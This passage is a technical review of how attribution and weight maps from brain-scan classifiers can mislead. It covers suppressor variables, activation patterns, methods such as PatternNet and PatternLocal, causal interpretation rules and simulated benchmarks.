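Haufe and colleagues imagine two measurement channels, which could be voxels or electrodes. The first picks up a signal of interest $s$, such as the presence or absence of an experimental condition, mixed with a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

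$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The first channel alone gives a poor estimate of $s$, and the second alone gives none. Subtracting the second from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best linear classifier has the weights $w = (1, -1)$. Its weight map shows equally large weights for both channels, although only the first contains the signal.

The second channel is a *suppressor variable*, an input that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in other inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example (XAI is short for explainable AI). Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose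 more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

A shortcut, such as a watermark that appears mostly on patients' images, predicts the label in that dataset, while a suppressor does not do so on its own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that attribution methods don't distinguish the two.

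The other common methods do no better than the weight map here. A recording with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$ has $x = (4, 3)$ and an output of 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, as it is for every recording, so input times gradient gives $(4, -3)$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because the gradient is constant along the path. Occlusion does too, since setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4. The scores add up to the output, as completeness requires, but most of their size comes from the heartbeat. For a recording with the same signal and $d = -3$, the scores become $(-2, 3)$, so the informative channel appears to count against the label and the uninformative channel in its favour.

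Averaging scores over many recordings can remove the suppressor. If $s = 1$ in each recording and the disturbance averages to zero, the second channel's score $-d$ also averages to zero, while the first channel's averages to 1. This requires the researcher to keep the signs of the scores. It also relies on the gradient being the same for every scan, which is true only of a linear model.

No method that uses only the network could solve the problem. Suppose the data were instead $x_1 = s/2 + d$ and $x_2 = -s/2 + d$. The best weights would again be $(1, -1)$, but now both channels would carry the signal. Because the two networks are identical, we need the data to tell whether the second channel is a suppressor. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* by noting that the direction of the weight vector depends largely on the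 disturbance it must cancel. According to Haufe and colleagues, non-zero weights on both channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

### An uninformative channel with twice the weight

One might hope that suppressors get small weights, so that a threshold would remove them. Haufe and colleagues constructed a second example to show that this can fail. Two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so they differ only in channel 1. Within each class, the noise has the covariance matrix

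$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best classifier for such data is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are the inverse noise covariance times the difference between the class means:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.90 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

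Channel 2 has the same distribution in both classes, but it gets twice the weight of channel 1 because the covariance between the channels is negative. When channel 2 is one unit high, the noise in channel 1 is on average $0.30/0.15 = 2$ units low, so adding twice channel 2 compensates for it. This reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and, with equally common classes, the error rate from 6.9% to 1.0%. The large weight therefore does not indicate a badly trained model.

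A channel that contains the signal can just as easily get a weight of zero. Suppose two channels have noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the signal is half as strong in channel 2 as in channel 1. The best weights are then proportional to $(1, 0)$, because channel 2 adds no information to channel 1. If the signal in channel 2 is only a quarter as strong, its weight becomes negative, even though the signal raises both channels. So neither the size nor the sign of a weight shows how the signal affects that channel.

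Large weights can also mislead readers about timing. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that detects the response to a stimulus using brain activity from before and after the stimulus. The difference between the two intervals is informative, so both may get large weights, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared.

*Regularisation*, which penalises large or numerous weights during training, does not solve the problem either. A penalty that sets most weights to zero makes the map tidier. But Haufe and colleagues note that a few weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and that many weights may be needed to extract a signal present in only one.

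### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the decoding model into a matching encoding model. Let $W$ hold one column of weights per output, so that the outputs are $\hat{s} = W^{\top}x$. They look for a matrix $A$ such that

$$x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the outputs. Assume that all variables have mean zero, and write $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ for the covariance matrices of the inputs and the outputs. Multiplying by $\hat{s}^{\top}$ and averaging over scans gives

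$$E[x\hat{s}^{\top}] = A\,\Sigma_{\hat{s}},$$

because the term with $\varepsilon$ vanishes. Substituting $\hat{s} = W^{\top}x$ on the left gives $E[xx^{\top}]W = \Sigma_x W$. Therefore

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}.$$

Each column of $A$ is an *activation pattern*, which gives the strength and sign of one extracted signal in each channel.

In the Gaussian example, $\Sigma_x$ must include the difference between the classes as well as the noise. Class means at ±1.5 add $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of channel 1, so

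$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing $\Sigma_x w$ by the variance of the output, $w^{\top}\Sigma_x w = 2.67$, gives the pattern $A = (1, 0)$, which is correctly zero at the channel with the larger weight. The formula also gives $(1, 0)$ in the heartbeat example.

Weights and patterns are proportional when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because $\Sigma_x$ then only rescales the weights. Haufe and colleagues mention only the need for uncorrelated channels, which they say real brain recordings hardly ever meet. More generally, for a single output, the two maps are proportional whenever $w$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$, but checking this requires computing $\Sigma_x w$.

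An activation pattern can mislead when the model's output is poor. Suppose that a poorly trained model of the heartbeat data ignores channel 2 and uses the weights $(1, 0)$. Its output, $s + d$, still contains the heartbeat. If $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 9, the pattern is $(1, 0.9)$. Channel 2 gets a high score, although it contains no signal and the model doesn't use it. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the decoding accuracy before deciding whether to interpret a pattern.

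A pattern also can't separate brain processes that occur together, so the pattern for one will include places that belong to the other. Haufe and colleagues consider this a milder fault, because those places do vary with the condition.

### What the multivariate model adds

For a single output, $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is just a number, and the formula reduces to

$$A_i \propto \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat{s}).$$

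The activation pattern thus consists of each voxel's covariance with the model's output. It takes little computation because it doesn't require the covariances between voxels, which would fill a matrix of 817 million entries in the film-clip study by Gotsopoulos and colleagues.

Getting such a map may not require training a multivariate model. For ordinary least-squares regression, the weights are $W = \Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. Inserting them into the formula cancels $\Sigma_x$ and leaves a map proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each voxel with the true label, which can be computed without the model. The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, where the pattern is the difference between the class means. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the map adds nothing to a voxel-by-voxel analysis. With regularisation or a different training objective,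 the equivalence is no longer exact. For example, a ridge penalty smooths the difference map according to the correlations in the data.

The multivariate model is still useful for detecting information that voxel-by-voxel tests miss. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when a decoder is tested on independent data, wrong assumptions about the noise reduce its accuracy, so the researcher is more likely to miss information than to report information that isn't there. Researchers can therefore use the decoder's accuracy to establish that a set of voxels contains information about the label, and the pattern to see which of those voxels the signal appears in.

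Covariance with the model's output is also worth mapping when the output differs from the label, because it shows what varies with the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than with the disease or task. It can also be computed for unlabelled scans.

### Which attribution methods highlight a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues extended the argument to other attribution methods by deriving formulas for their scores. In their model, the classes have means of ±1 in channel 1 and zero in channel 2. The noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier then has weights in the ratio

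$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

so the suppressor gets a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated. The table gives the suppressor's score under several methods. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for randomly altered versions of one input. SHAP is a family of approximations to Shapley values. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of the model's expected output across the values of one input.

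| Method | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_2$ |
| LIME | roughly proportional to $w_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $\bar{x}$ | $w_2(x_2 - \bar{x}_2)$ |
| SHAP, treating inputs as independent | $w_2 x_2$ |
| Increase in squared error after removing the input | $w_2^2\sigma_2^2$ |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling the input across scans | $2w_2^2\sigma_2^2$ |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
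| FIRM | 0 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which a linear model cannot produce. The table has the corrected expression, and the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

The two rows on squared error show why a map that highlights a suppressor can do well in a deletion test.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues say the methods produce the zeros because they explicitly use the correlations in the training data. However, using those correlations doesn't guarantee a zero. One version of SHAP uses them to fill in missing inputs with values that are typical given the known ones, but it still gives the suppressor a non-zero score that depends on the value of channel 1.

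These results cover the ideal case where the suppressor is unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues expect real suppressors to contain a little of the signal, and say it is then unclear what score would be correct.

### Patterns for nonlinear networks

A researcher can compute the covariance of each voxel with the output of any network, linear or not. But this gives one map for the whole dataset, and it is blank where the label depends on a combination of inputs. Two methods are designed to find patterns for individual scans.

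Kindermans and colleagues apply the idea to each unit of a network separately. They argue that an explanation method should at least work for a linear model, the simplest neural network, and that several popular methods don't. On the heartbeat data, guided backpropagation returns the weights. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation returns $w_i x_i$, which includes the disturbance. The disturbance cancels when the network sums these products, but it remains in a map that shows each one separately.

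Their first step is to estimate a pattern for each unit. If the unit computes $y = w^{\top}x$ from its inputs, the linear estimate is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)},$$

which is Haufe and colleagues' formula for one output. If a ReLU follows, the weights need to cancel the disturbance only when $y > 0$. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for those inputs:

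$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^{\top}\big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

where $E_+$ is the average over inputs with $y > 0$. A program then runs the usual backward pass with different weights. *PatternNet* replaces each $w$ with $a_+$ and estimates the signal that the network detected. *PatternAttribution* uses the products $w_i a_{+,i}$ and estimates how much each part of that signal contributed to the output. For the heartbeat data, both return $(1, 0)$.

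Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimates on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder predicts the output poorly. Using the weights as the signal direction worked reasonably well in the first layer, but in higher layers it was not much better than using random directions. The learned patterns did far better, as expected, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from this criterion. The poor result for the weights is more informative because it suggests that in deep networks, too, much of a unit's weight serves to cancel disturbances.

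In a second test they replaced image patches with their average colour, starting with those that scored highest. PatternAttribution with the two-part estimate reduced the network's confidence fastest, while the linear estimate did worse than using the weights. Deletion tests like this one can't show that a method avoids suppressors. A correct pattern for every unit also doesn't guarantee a correct map for the whole network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that both methods have shown weaknesses in nonlinear tests with suppressors.

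Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, *PatternLocal*, treats the network as approximately linear around one scan $x_\star$. The program first obtains local weights $w$, for instance from LIME or the gradient. It then takes real scans from the training data, gives more influence to those that resemble $x_\star$, and computes $\tilde{y} = w^{\top}x$ for each. Finally, it calculates the activation pattern in this neighbourhood:

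$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\star(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_\star(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

where the star means that similar scans count for more and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when data are scarce. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde{y}$ and not the true label because the label would explain the task and not the network.

They illustrate the method with a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the label depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent with mean zero, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1. Then

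$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \quad x_2 = s_2 - d, \quad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the disturbance from the other two inputs:

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2.$$

Its gradient, expressed in terms of the signals, is

$$w = (s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2).$$

For a scan with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -2$, this is $(-2, 1, 3)$, so the suppressor gets the largest score. Now consider the covariance of $x_3$ with the local output. The disturbance enters $x_1$ with a plus sign, $x_2$ with a minus sign and $x_3$ with a plus sign, so

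$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, \tilde{y}) = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = \sigma_d^2\,(s_2 - s_1 + s_1 - s_2) = 0.$$

The same calculation for the other inputs gives $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the pattern is proportional to $(-2, 1, 0)$.

The exact zero holds only if the inputs have the same covariance near $x_\star$ as in the whole dataset. Giving more influence to scans similar to $x_\star$ changes that covariance. Suppose all three underlying variables are Gaussian with variance 1 and a scan's influence falls off as a Gaussian function of its distance from $x_\star$, with width $h$. The pattern, scaled to keep the first entry at −2, is then as follows.

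| Width $h$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.99 | 2.96 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, PatternLocal returns nearly the same map as the gradient. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but includes scans for which the local weights may no longer apply. In their benchmarks, Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width by comparing maps with a known answer, which isn't available for a patient's scan. The method also needs enough training scans similar to the one being explained, with the same anatomy in the same place, which registration helps achieve. Grouping neighbouring pixels before the analysis reduces the amount of data needed but loses detail.

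The XOR example also shows that the usual definition of an important input is incomplete. Wilming, Budding and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Here $x_1$ by itself is not, because $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of $x_1$. The same is true of $x_2$. By that definition all three inputs are unimportant, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together carry information about the label and $x_3$ only removes noise. For networks that depend on combinations of regions, the definition would have to refer to the signals behind the measurements, which researchers know only when they have created the data themselves.

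### Whether highlighting a suppressor is a mistake

One defense of attribution maps is that the network does use the suppressor, which Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept. In the heartbeat example, both channels influence the model, although only channel 1 is associated with the label, so a map that highlights both is faithful to the network.

That map is the right one for some purposes. Dropping channel 2 from the Gaussian example because its activation pattern was zero would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%. A hospital also needs to know whether its classifier depends on a channel that might fail or behave differently on another scanner. But it is a mistake to read the same map as a picture of the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues add that the map can mislead people who check models for bias. A model that uses a sensitive attribute may only be removing variation related to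 that attribute from other inputs, as in the blood marker example.

*Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* (Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda, 2018) questions how often suppressors cause problems in practice. The researchers took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy and kept the 38 clean channels. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial response to selected channels in one of them. The noise was real, but they knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the strength of the response from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels containing it from 2 to 38. Then they trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a method that learns a weight for each channel as a whole.

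Channels without the signal sometimes ranked above channels with it, mainly when the signal was weak, but they seldom reached the top ten. The problem disappeared at high signal strengths. The voxel-by-voxel alternative, which tests each channel separately, produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, and they suggest that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals.

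The formula for the best weights doesn't support that last explanation, because the ratio $w_2/w_1$ depends on the noise and not on the strength of the signal. Doubling the distance between the class means in the Gaussian example leaves the weights at $(1, 2)$. More likely, the classifiers did not learn the best weights. They were trained on 116 trials, each with 38,038 inputs (one for each channel and time point), which is far too little data to estimate the noise correlations well. Training also penalised large weights. In the Gaussian example, a ridge penalty of size $\lambda$ changes the ratio to $0.30/(0.15 + \lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ reduces it from 2 to 0.26. When the signal is strong, a classifier can separate the trials without cancelling much noise. The preprocessing may also have helped, because subtracting the average of all channels removes some shared noise before training.

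If this is right, the study is reassuring about small, heavily regularised models. It is less informative about networks trained on thousands of scans, which have more opportunity to learn how the noise is correlated. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they did not vary the correlation between channels, the quantity that determines a suppressor's weight. They also say it is hard to know which of their simulated situations a real dataset resembles.

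### From relevance to causes

Researchers often want to go further and conclude that a condition changed activity in a region, or that the region produced a behaviour. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which of these conclusions researchers can draw from encoding models and which from decoding models. They call a region relevant in encoding if its activity depends statistically on the condition. It is relevant in decoding if its activity still provides information about the condition once the activity of all other measured regions is known.

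What we can infer about cause depends on whether the experimental condition or the brain activity came first. In a stimulus-based experiment, such as playing sounds, the stimulus comes first and the experimenter can randomise it. If a region's activity then depends on the stimulus, the stimulus affected the region, because randomisation rules out a common cause. In a response-based experiment, such as predicting a movement from the activity before it, the experimenter cannot randomise the response. A region whose activity varies with the response may help cause it, or something else may influence both.

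Relevance in decoding alone does not show whether a region responds to the stimulus. If the stimulus affects region 1, and region 2 also affects region 1, then region 2 acts as a suppressor, which helps to decode the stimulus without responding to it. If the stimulus affects region 1 and region 1 affects region 2, then region 2 responds to the stimulus but is irrelevant in decoding once region 1 is known. Knowing both whether a region responds to the stimulus and whether it is relevant in decoding permits more conclusions.

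| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
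| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

"Direct" here means that the effect doesn't pass through another measured region. Weichwald and colleagues use "context" to mean information that helps to interpret activity elsewhere. They consider a region that provides context useful evidence about how regions influence one another, whereas other researchers had called such a region a confound.

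They applied the rules to electrical recordings from the scalp while volunteers either rested or planned to reach for a target. The results suggested that the instruction to plan directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, the visual cortex or both, and that it affected rhythms in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex only through other regions. Their response-based example is the claim that the amygdala improves memory by influencing the hippocampus. If amygdala activity predicts memory but adds nothing once hippocampal activity is known, the claim could be true, but the hippocampus could instead influence both the amygdala and memory. The data would show only that the amygdala isn't a direct cause.

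Activation patterns supply an encoding model to go with a linear classifier's decoding model, which makes these rules easier to apply. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means independence. In the Gaussian example, channel 2 has a large weight but a pattern value of zero, so it provides context and is neither an effect nor a cause.

The rules assume that the researcher can detect every dependence and that no two influences cancel exactly. The table would also be wrong if the left and right hippocampus carried exactly the same information. Each would then be irrelevant in decoding given the other, and the table would classify both as indirect effects. An attribution map does not test relevance in decoding, because it describes one trained network, which may use only one of two equally useful regions.

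Classifiers of disease fit neither type of experiment. Researchers cannot randomise who gets Alzheimer's disease, so a difference between patients and healthy people may be an effect of the disease or share a cause with it, such as age. An activation pattern can therefore support the claim that a region varies with the diagnosis, but showing that the disease damaged the region requires other evidence, such as scans of the same people before and after they fell ill.

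## Simulated data: recovering signals planted by the experimenter

The formulas for suppressors and activation patterns describe an ideal classifier, but real classifiers learn from a limited number of noisy scans, and deep networks are too complicated to analyze by hand. Researchers therefore also train classifiers on simulated data and compare the attribution maps with where they planted the signal.

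### One signal and one distractor

Haufe and colleagues extended their two-channel example to 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal, which was the class label plus random noise, appeared in the upper left and lower left corners with opposite signs. A distractor unrelated to the label appeared in the upper left corner and in the upper right, where there was no signal. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, which was correlated across channels. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings, drew new noise correlations for each dataset, and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) with and without a penalty on the weights.

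| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute size | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner. These values were so stable across datasets that, according to Haufe and colleagues, a statistical test would find them significant. Repeating the experiment would therefore highlight the same wrong region. The penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern but did not remove this error.

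The simple covariance did as well as the activation patterns, as expected from the algebra. The correlation did worse because it divides by each channel's standard deviation, which the distractor inflates in the upper left.

This simulation favours activation patterns because its data follow the linear model that the formula assumes and 1,000 recordings are plenty for 64 channels. Whole-brain scans, by contrast, have far more voxels than training samples.

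### Five categories in a whole-brain scan

Gotsopoulos and colleagues made simulated data from their film-clip recordings, with 2,100 samples of 28,586 voxels each. They removed the real effects by shuffling the voxels in each sample and assigning the samples to the five categories at random. Then they planted a pattern for each category by adding random values to chosen voxels. These values had a mean of only 0.05 and a variance of 1.

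| Scenario | Planted patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each category has a tenth of the voxels and shares half of them with the next category and half with the previous one |
| 2 | Category 1 has a hundredth of the voxels, category 2 a fifth and the others a tenth each. Categories 4 and 5 have identical patterns, which contain category 1's. Category 3 overlaps by half with category 2 |
| 3 | The patterns of scenario 2 appear twice, with means of 0.05 and 0.07, and in the second copy they belong to different categories |

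A shift of 0.05 is very hard to detect in a single voxel. With 420 samples in the category and 1,680 in the others, the expected t-value is about 1 at most, and no voxel passed a conventional test. The network, which had no hidden layers, still classified the samples better than chance in every scenario. In scenario 2 it did so even for categories 4 and 5, because it confused them with each other but not with the rest.

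Gotsopoulos and colleagues computed the three maps described earlier (the raw weights, the weight times the voxel's value, and the change in output after removing a voxel) and a fourth using LRP. In this network, LRP's basic rule gives the weight-times-value map, rescaled so that its values sum to the output.

They did 1,000 training runs with the correct labels, and in each run they left out each volunteer in turn and tested the network on that person. They used the runs with shuffled labels to set a threshold for each voxel, here at p < 0.01. At that level, about 286 voxels would pass by chance in any one run, so they also counted how many of the 1,000 runs with correct labels each voxel passed in. They used a further set of shuffled runs to find how high this count could get by chance.

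The maps recovered the planted patterns that the voxel-by-voxel tests had missed. In the first two scenarios, the number of voxels with high counts also indicated the size of the pattern, but it did not in scenario 3, where the signal varied in strength, or in real scans.

The raw weights did worst. Their chance threshold was too lenient, and they marked too many voxels outside the planted patterns. Gotsopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the weights come entirely from the training data. The other maps also use the values in the left-out person's scans. A voxel that got a large weight through a coincidence in the training scans is unlikely to show the same coincidence in a new person, so the products of its weight and the new scan values probably average out.

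Haufe and colleagues' weights failed for a different reason, correlated noise. Gotsopoulos and colleagues seem to have shuffled the voxels differently in each sample, which would have destroyed any correlation between them. If so, their data contained no suppressors, and the simulation can't show whether the three better maps would have avoided them, though the mathematical results suggest they would not. The 1,000 runs also all used the same scans, so a high count shows that a voxel's score survives retraining, not that it would reappear in a new group of volunteers.

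Gotsopoulos and colleagues list other differences from real recordings. Their planted patterns were in exactly the same place in every person, and the signal was equally clear throughout the brain.

### Emotional films and viewed objects

They then applied the procedure to two real datasets. The first was the unaltered film-clip data from 21 volunteers. The map for disgust, which the network recognised best, included the amygdala, insula and thalamus, all of which earlier research had linked to emotion. But it also included large parts of the visual areas.

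Gotsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the network was not classifying emotional experience alone. Disgusting clips may look different from happy ones, and a network can use that difference whatever the viewer feels. The researchers suggest leaving out the visual regions or evoking emotions through several senses. The map was useful because it revealed a possible problem that the accuracy figure could not, but it didn't show how much of the accuracy came from the clips' appearance.

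The second dataset came from Haxby and colleagues' 2001 study, in which six people viewed pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and meaningless patterns. The maps covered mainly visual areas, and those for different categories overlapped heavily, which agrees with the original study.

Some voxels in the emotion data passed the threshold in more than 500 of the 1,000 runs even though their activity hardly differed between categories (a t-value below 1). For sadness, these voxels formed three regions. Gotsopoulos and colleagues attribute this to complex interactions between voxels and see it as an advantage over voxel-by-voxel tests. However, suppressor voxels would produce the same result. Their simulation showed that the method can find weak planted signals, but if the simulated data contained no correlated noise, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

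### Planted activity in deeper networks

*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) compared linear models with networks that have hidden layers. The simulated brain scans were 32 × 32 pixel images in three classes, A, B and C. Each class activated one small square of its own, one square shared with each of the other two classes, and three squares common to all classes. Every pixel also had independent random noise.

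The common squares are as bright as the others but carry no information about the class. McClure and colleagues therefore defined the correct map for a class as its template minus the average of all three templates. For class A, this gives 2/3 at A's own square, 1/3 at the squares it shares with B or C, and 0 at the common squares. The value is −1/3 at the squares that belong only to B or only to C, and −2/3 at the square that B and C share, where activity is the strongest evidence against A. They scored each map by its correlation with the correct map. In a separate test, they checked whether a map showed which changes would turn an image of one class into another.

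They also tried *adversarial training*, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. During training, a program looks for the small change to each image that most reduces the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It makes this change to the image, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway.

All the models classified the test images perfectly, but their maps differed widely in quality. When the squares were in the same place in every image, the best map of a class came from a simple model that compares an image with the average of each class. The adversarially trained models did better when each square could shift by a pixel between artificial people. The gradient-times-input maps, which McClure and colleagues also used to represent LRP and DeepLIFT, mostly followed the brightness of the image.

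McClure and colleagues also made the same comparison on real scans, using task recordings of 965 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans of healthy volunteers. The models had to identify which of seven tasks a person was doing. Siblings were kept in the same part of the data, so no model could gain from having trained on a test person's sibling. To approximate the correct answer, the researchers subtracted each person's average activity map over all the tasks from that person's map for each task.

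The adversarially trained convolutional network had the best maps on both tests. Its accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 98.4% for the same network after ordinary training. The model based on class averages, which had done well when the squares stayed in place, now had the worst maps of each class and an accuracy of 91.3%. SmoothGrad did worse than adversarial training even though McClure and colleagues had chosen its noise level to give the best maps on the validation data.

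So classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can have maps of very different quality. But adversarial training improves the map by changing the network, so it doesn't help explain a classifier already in use unless the classifier can be retrained. The reference answer for the real scans is also weaker than a planted one, because it shows where a person's activity differed between tasks, and a network may have used only some of those differences. The noise in the artificial images was independent from pixel to pixel, so those images did not test for suppressors.

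### Artificial lesions in MRI slices

Researchers have planted lesions in structural scans. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (2021), Budding, Eitel and colleagues trained networks to tell images with two small round lesions from images with no lesions. One set of images had slices of real brain scans as backgrounds, and the other had Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that resembles clouds. The lesions were the same in both sets. The networks' average accuracy was 94.2% with brain backgrounds and 98.3% with Perlin noise.

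The background strongly affected the maps. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet largely reproduced the background instead of marking only the lesions. The gradient and the basic rule of LRP gave clearer maps on brain slices than on Perlin noise, while PatternAttribution gave clearer maps on Perlin noise. A ranking of methods on artificial textures may therefore not hold for brain images.

The gradient, basic LRP and PatternAttribution also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on brain backgrounds. This error would be alarming in a clinic, but the published scores don't count it because they cover only images with lesions. The correct map for a lesion-free image is also hard to define, because the evidence is the absence of lesions everywhere.

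The choice of metric also matters. The area under the ROC curve, a common metric, is the probability that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. Almost every method did well on it, including those whose maps looked poor. The two lesions cover only about 160 of 26,880 pixels, so even at a value of 0.9, a lesion pixel ranks on average below about 2,700 background pixels, roughly 17 times the area of the lesions. Budding and colleagues place more trust in metrics that focus on the highest-scoring pixels.

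Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, avoided a lesion-free class by using two kinds of lesion. They took slices from scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five lesions to each slice. The lesions on a slice were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to classify which. They measured roundness as $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is the area and $p$ the perimeter, which equals 1 for a circle. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

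They mainly studied *pre-training*, in which a network first learns another task because data for the task of interest are scarce. They pre-trained one version of the network to classify everyday photographs and the other to tell women's brain scans from men's. They then retrained the network on the lesions, updating as little as the first few layers or as much as the whole network. They scored each map by its precision, which is the share of its $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the lesions, where $n$ is the number of pixels the lesions cover.

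More accurate networks generally had better maps. Networks first trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better maps. Among the 2,371 images that every network classified correctly, precision for single images still ranged from very good to very poor. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence that one patient's map is right.

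Some of that spread may come from which pixels the network uses rather than from errors in the attribution methods. All the lesions on a slice have the same type, so a network can classify the slice using only one of them. Suppose it uses one of four lesions of equal size, and a map marks exactly that one. The map would be faithful to the network, but its precision would be only about 0.25, because the other three quarters of the top $n$ pixels would have to come from elsewhere. The experimenter knows where the signal is but not how much of it the network used. Oliveira and colleagues also point out that pixels outside the lesions can act as suppressors, by helping the network subtract background brain tissue.

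### PatternLocal on two benchmarks

A score can allow for a network that uses only part of the signal by penalising only attribution outside the planted region. Gjølbye and colleagues included such a score when they tested PatternLocal, their method for removing suppressors from the maps of nonlinear networks. They tested it on the artificial lesions and on an earlier benchmark introduced in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023).

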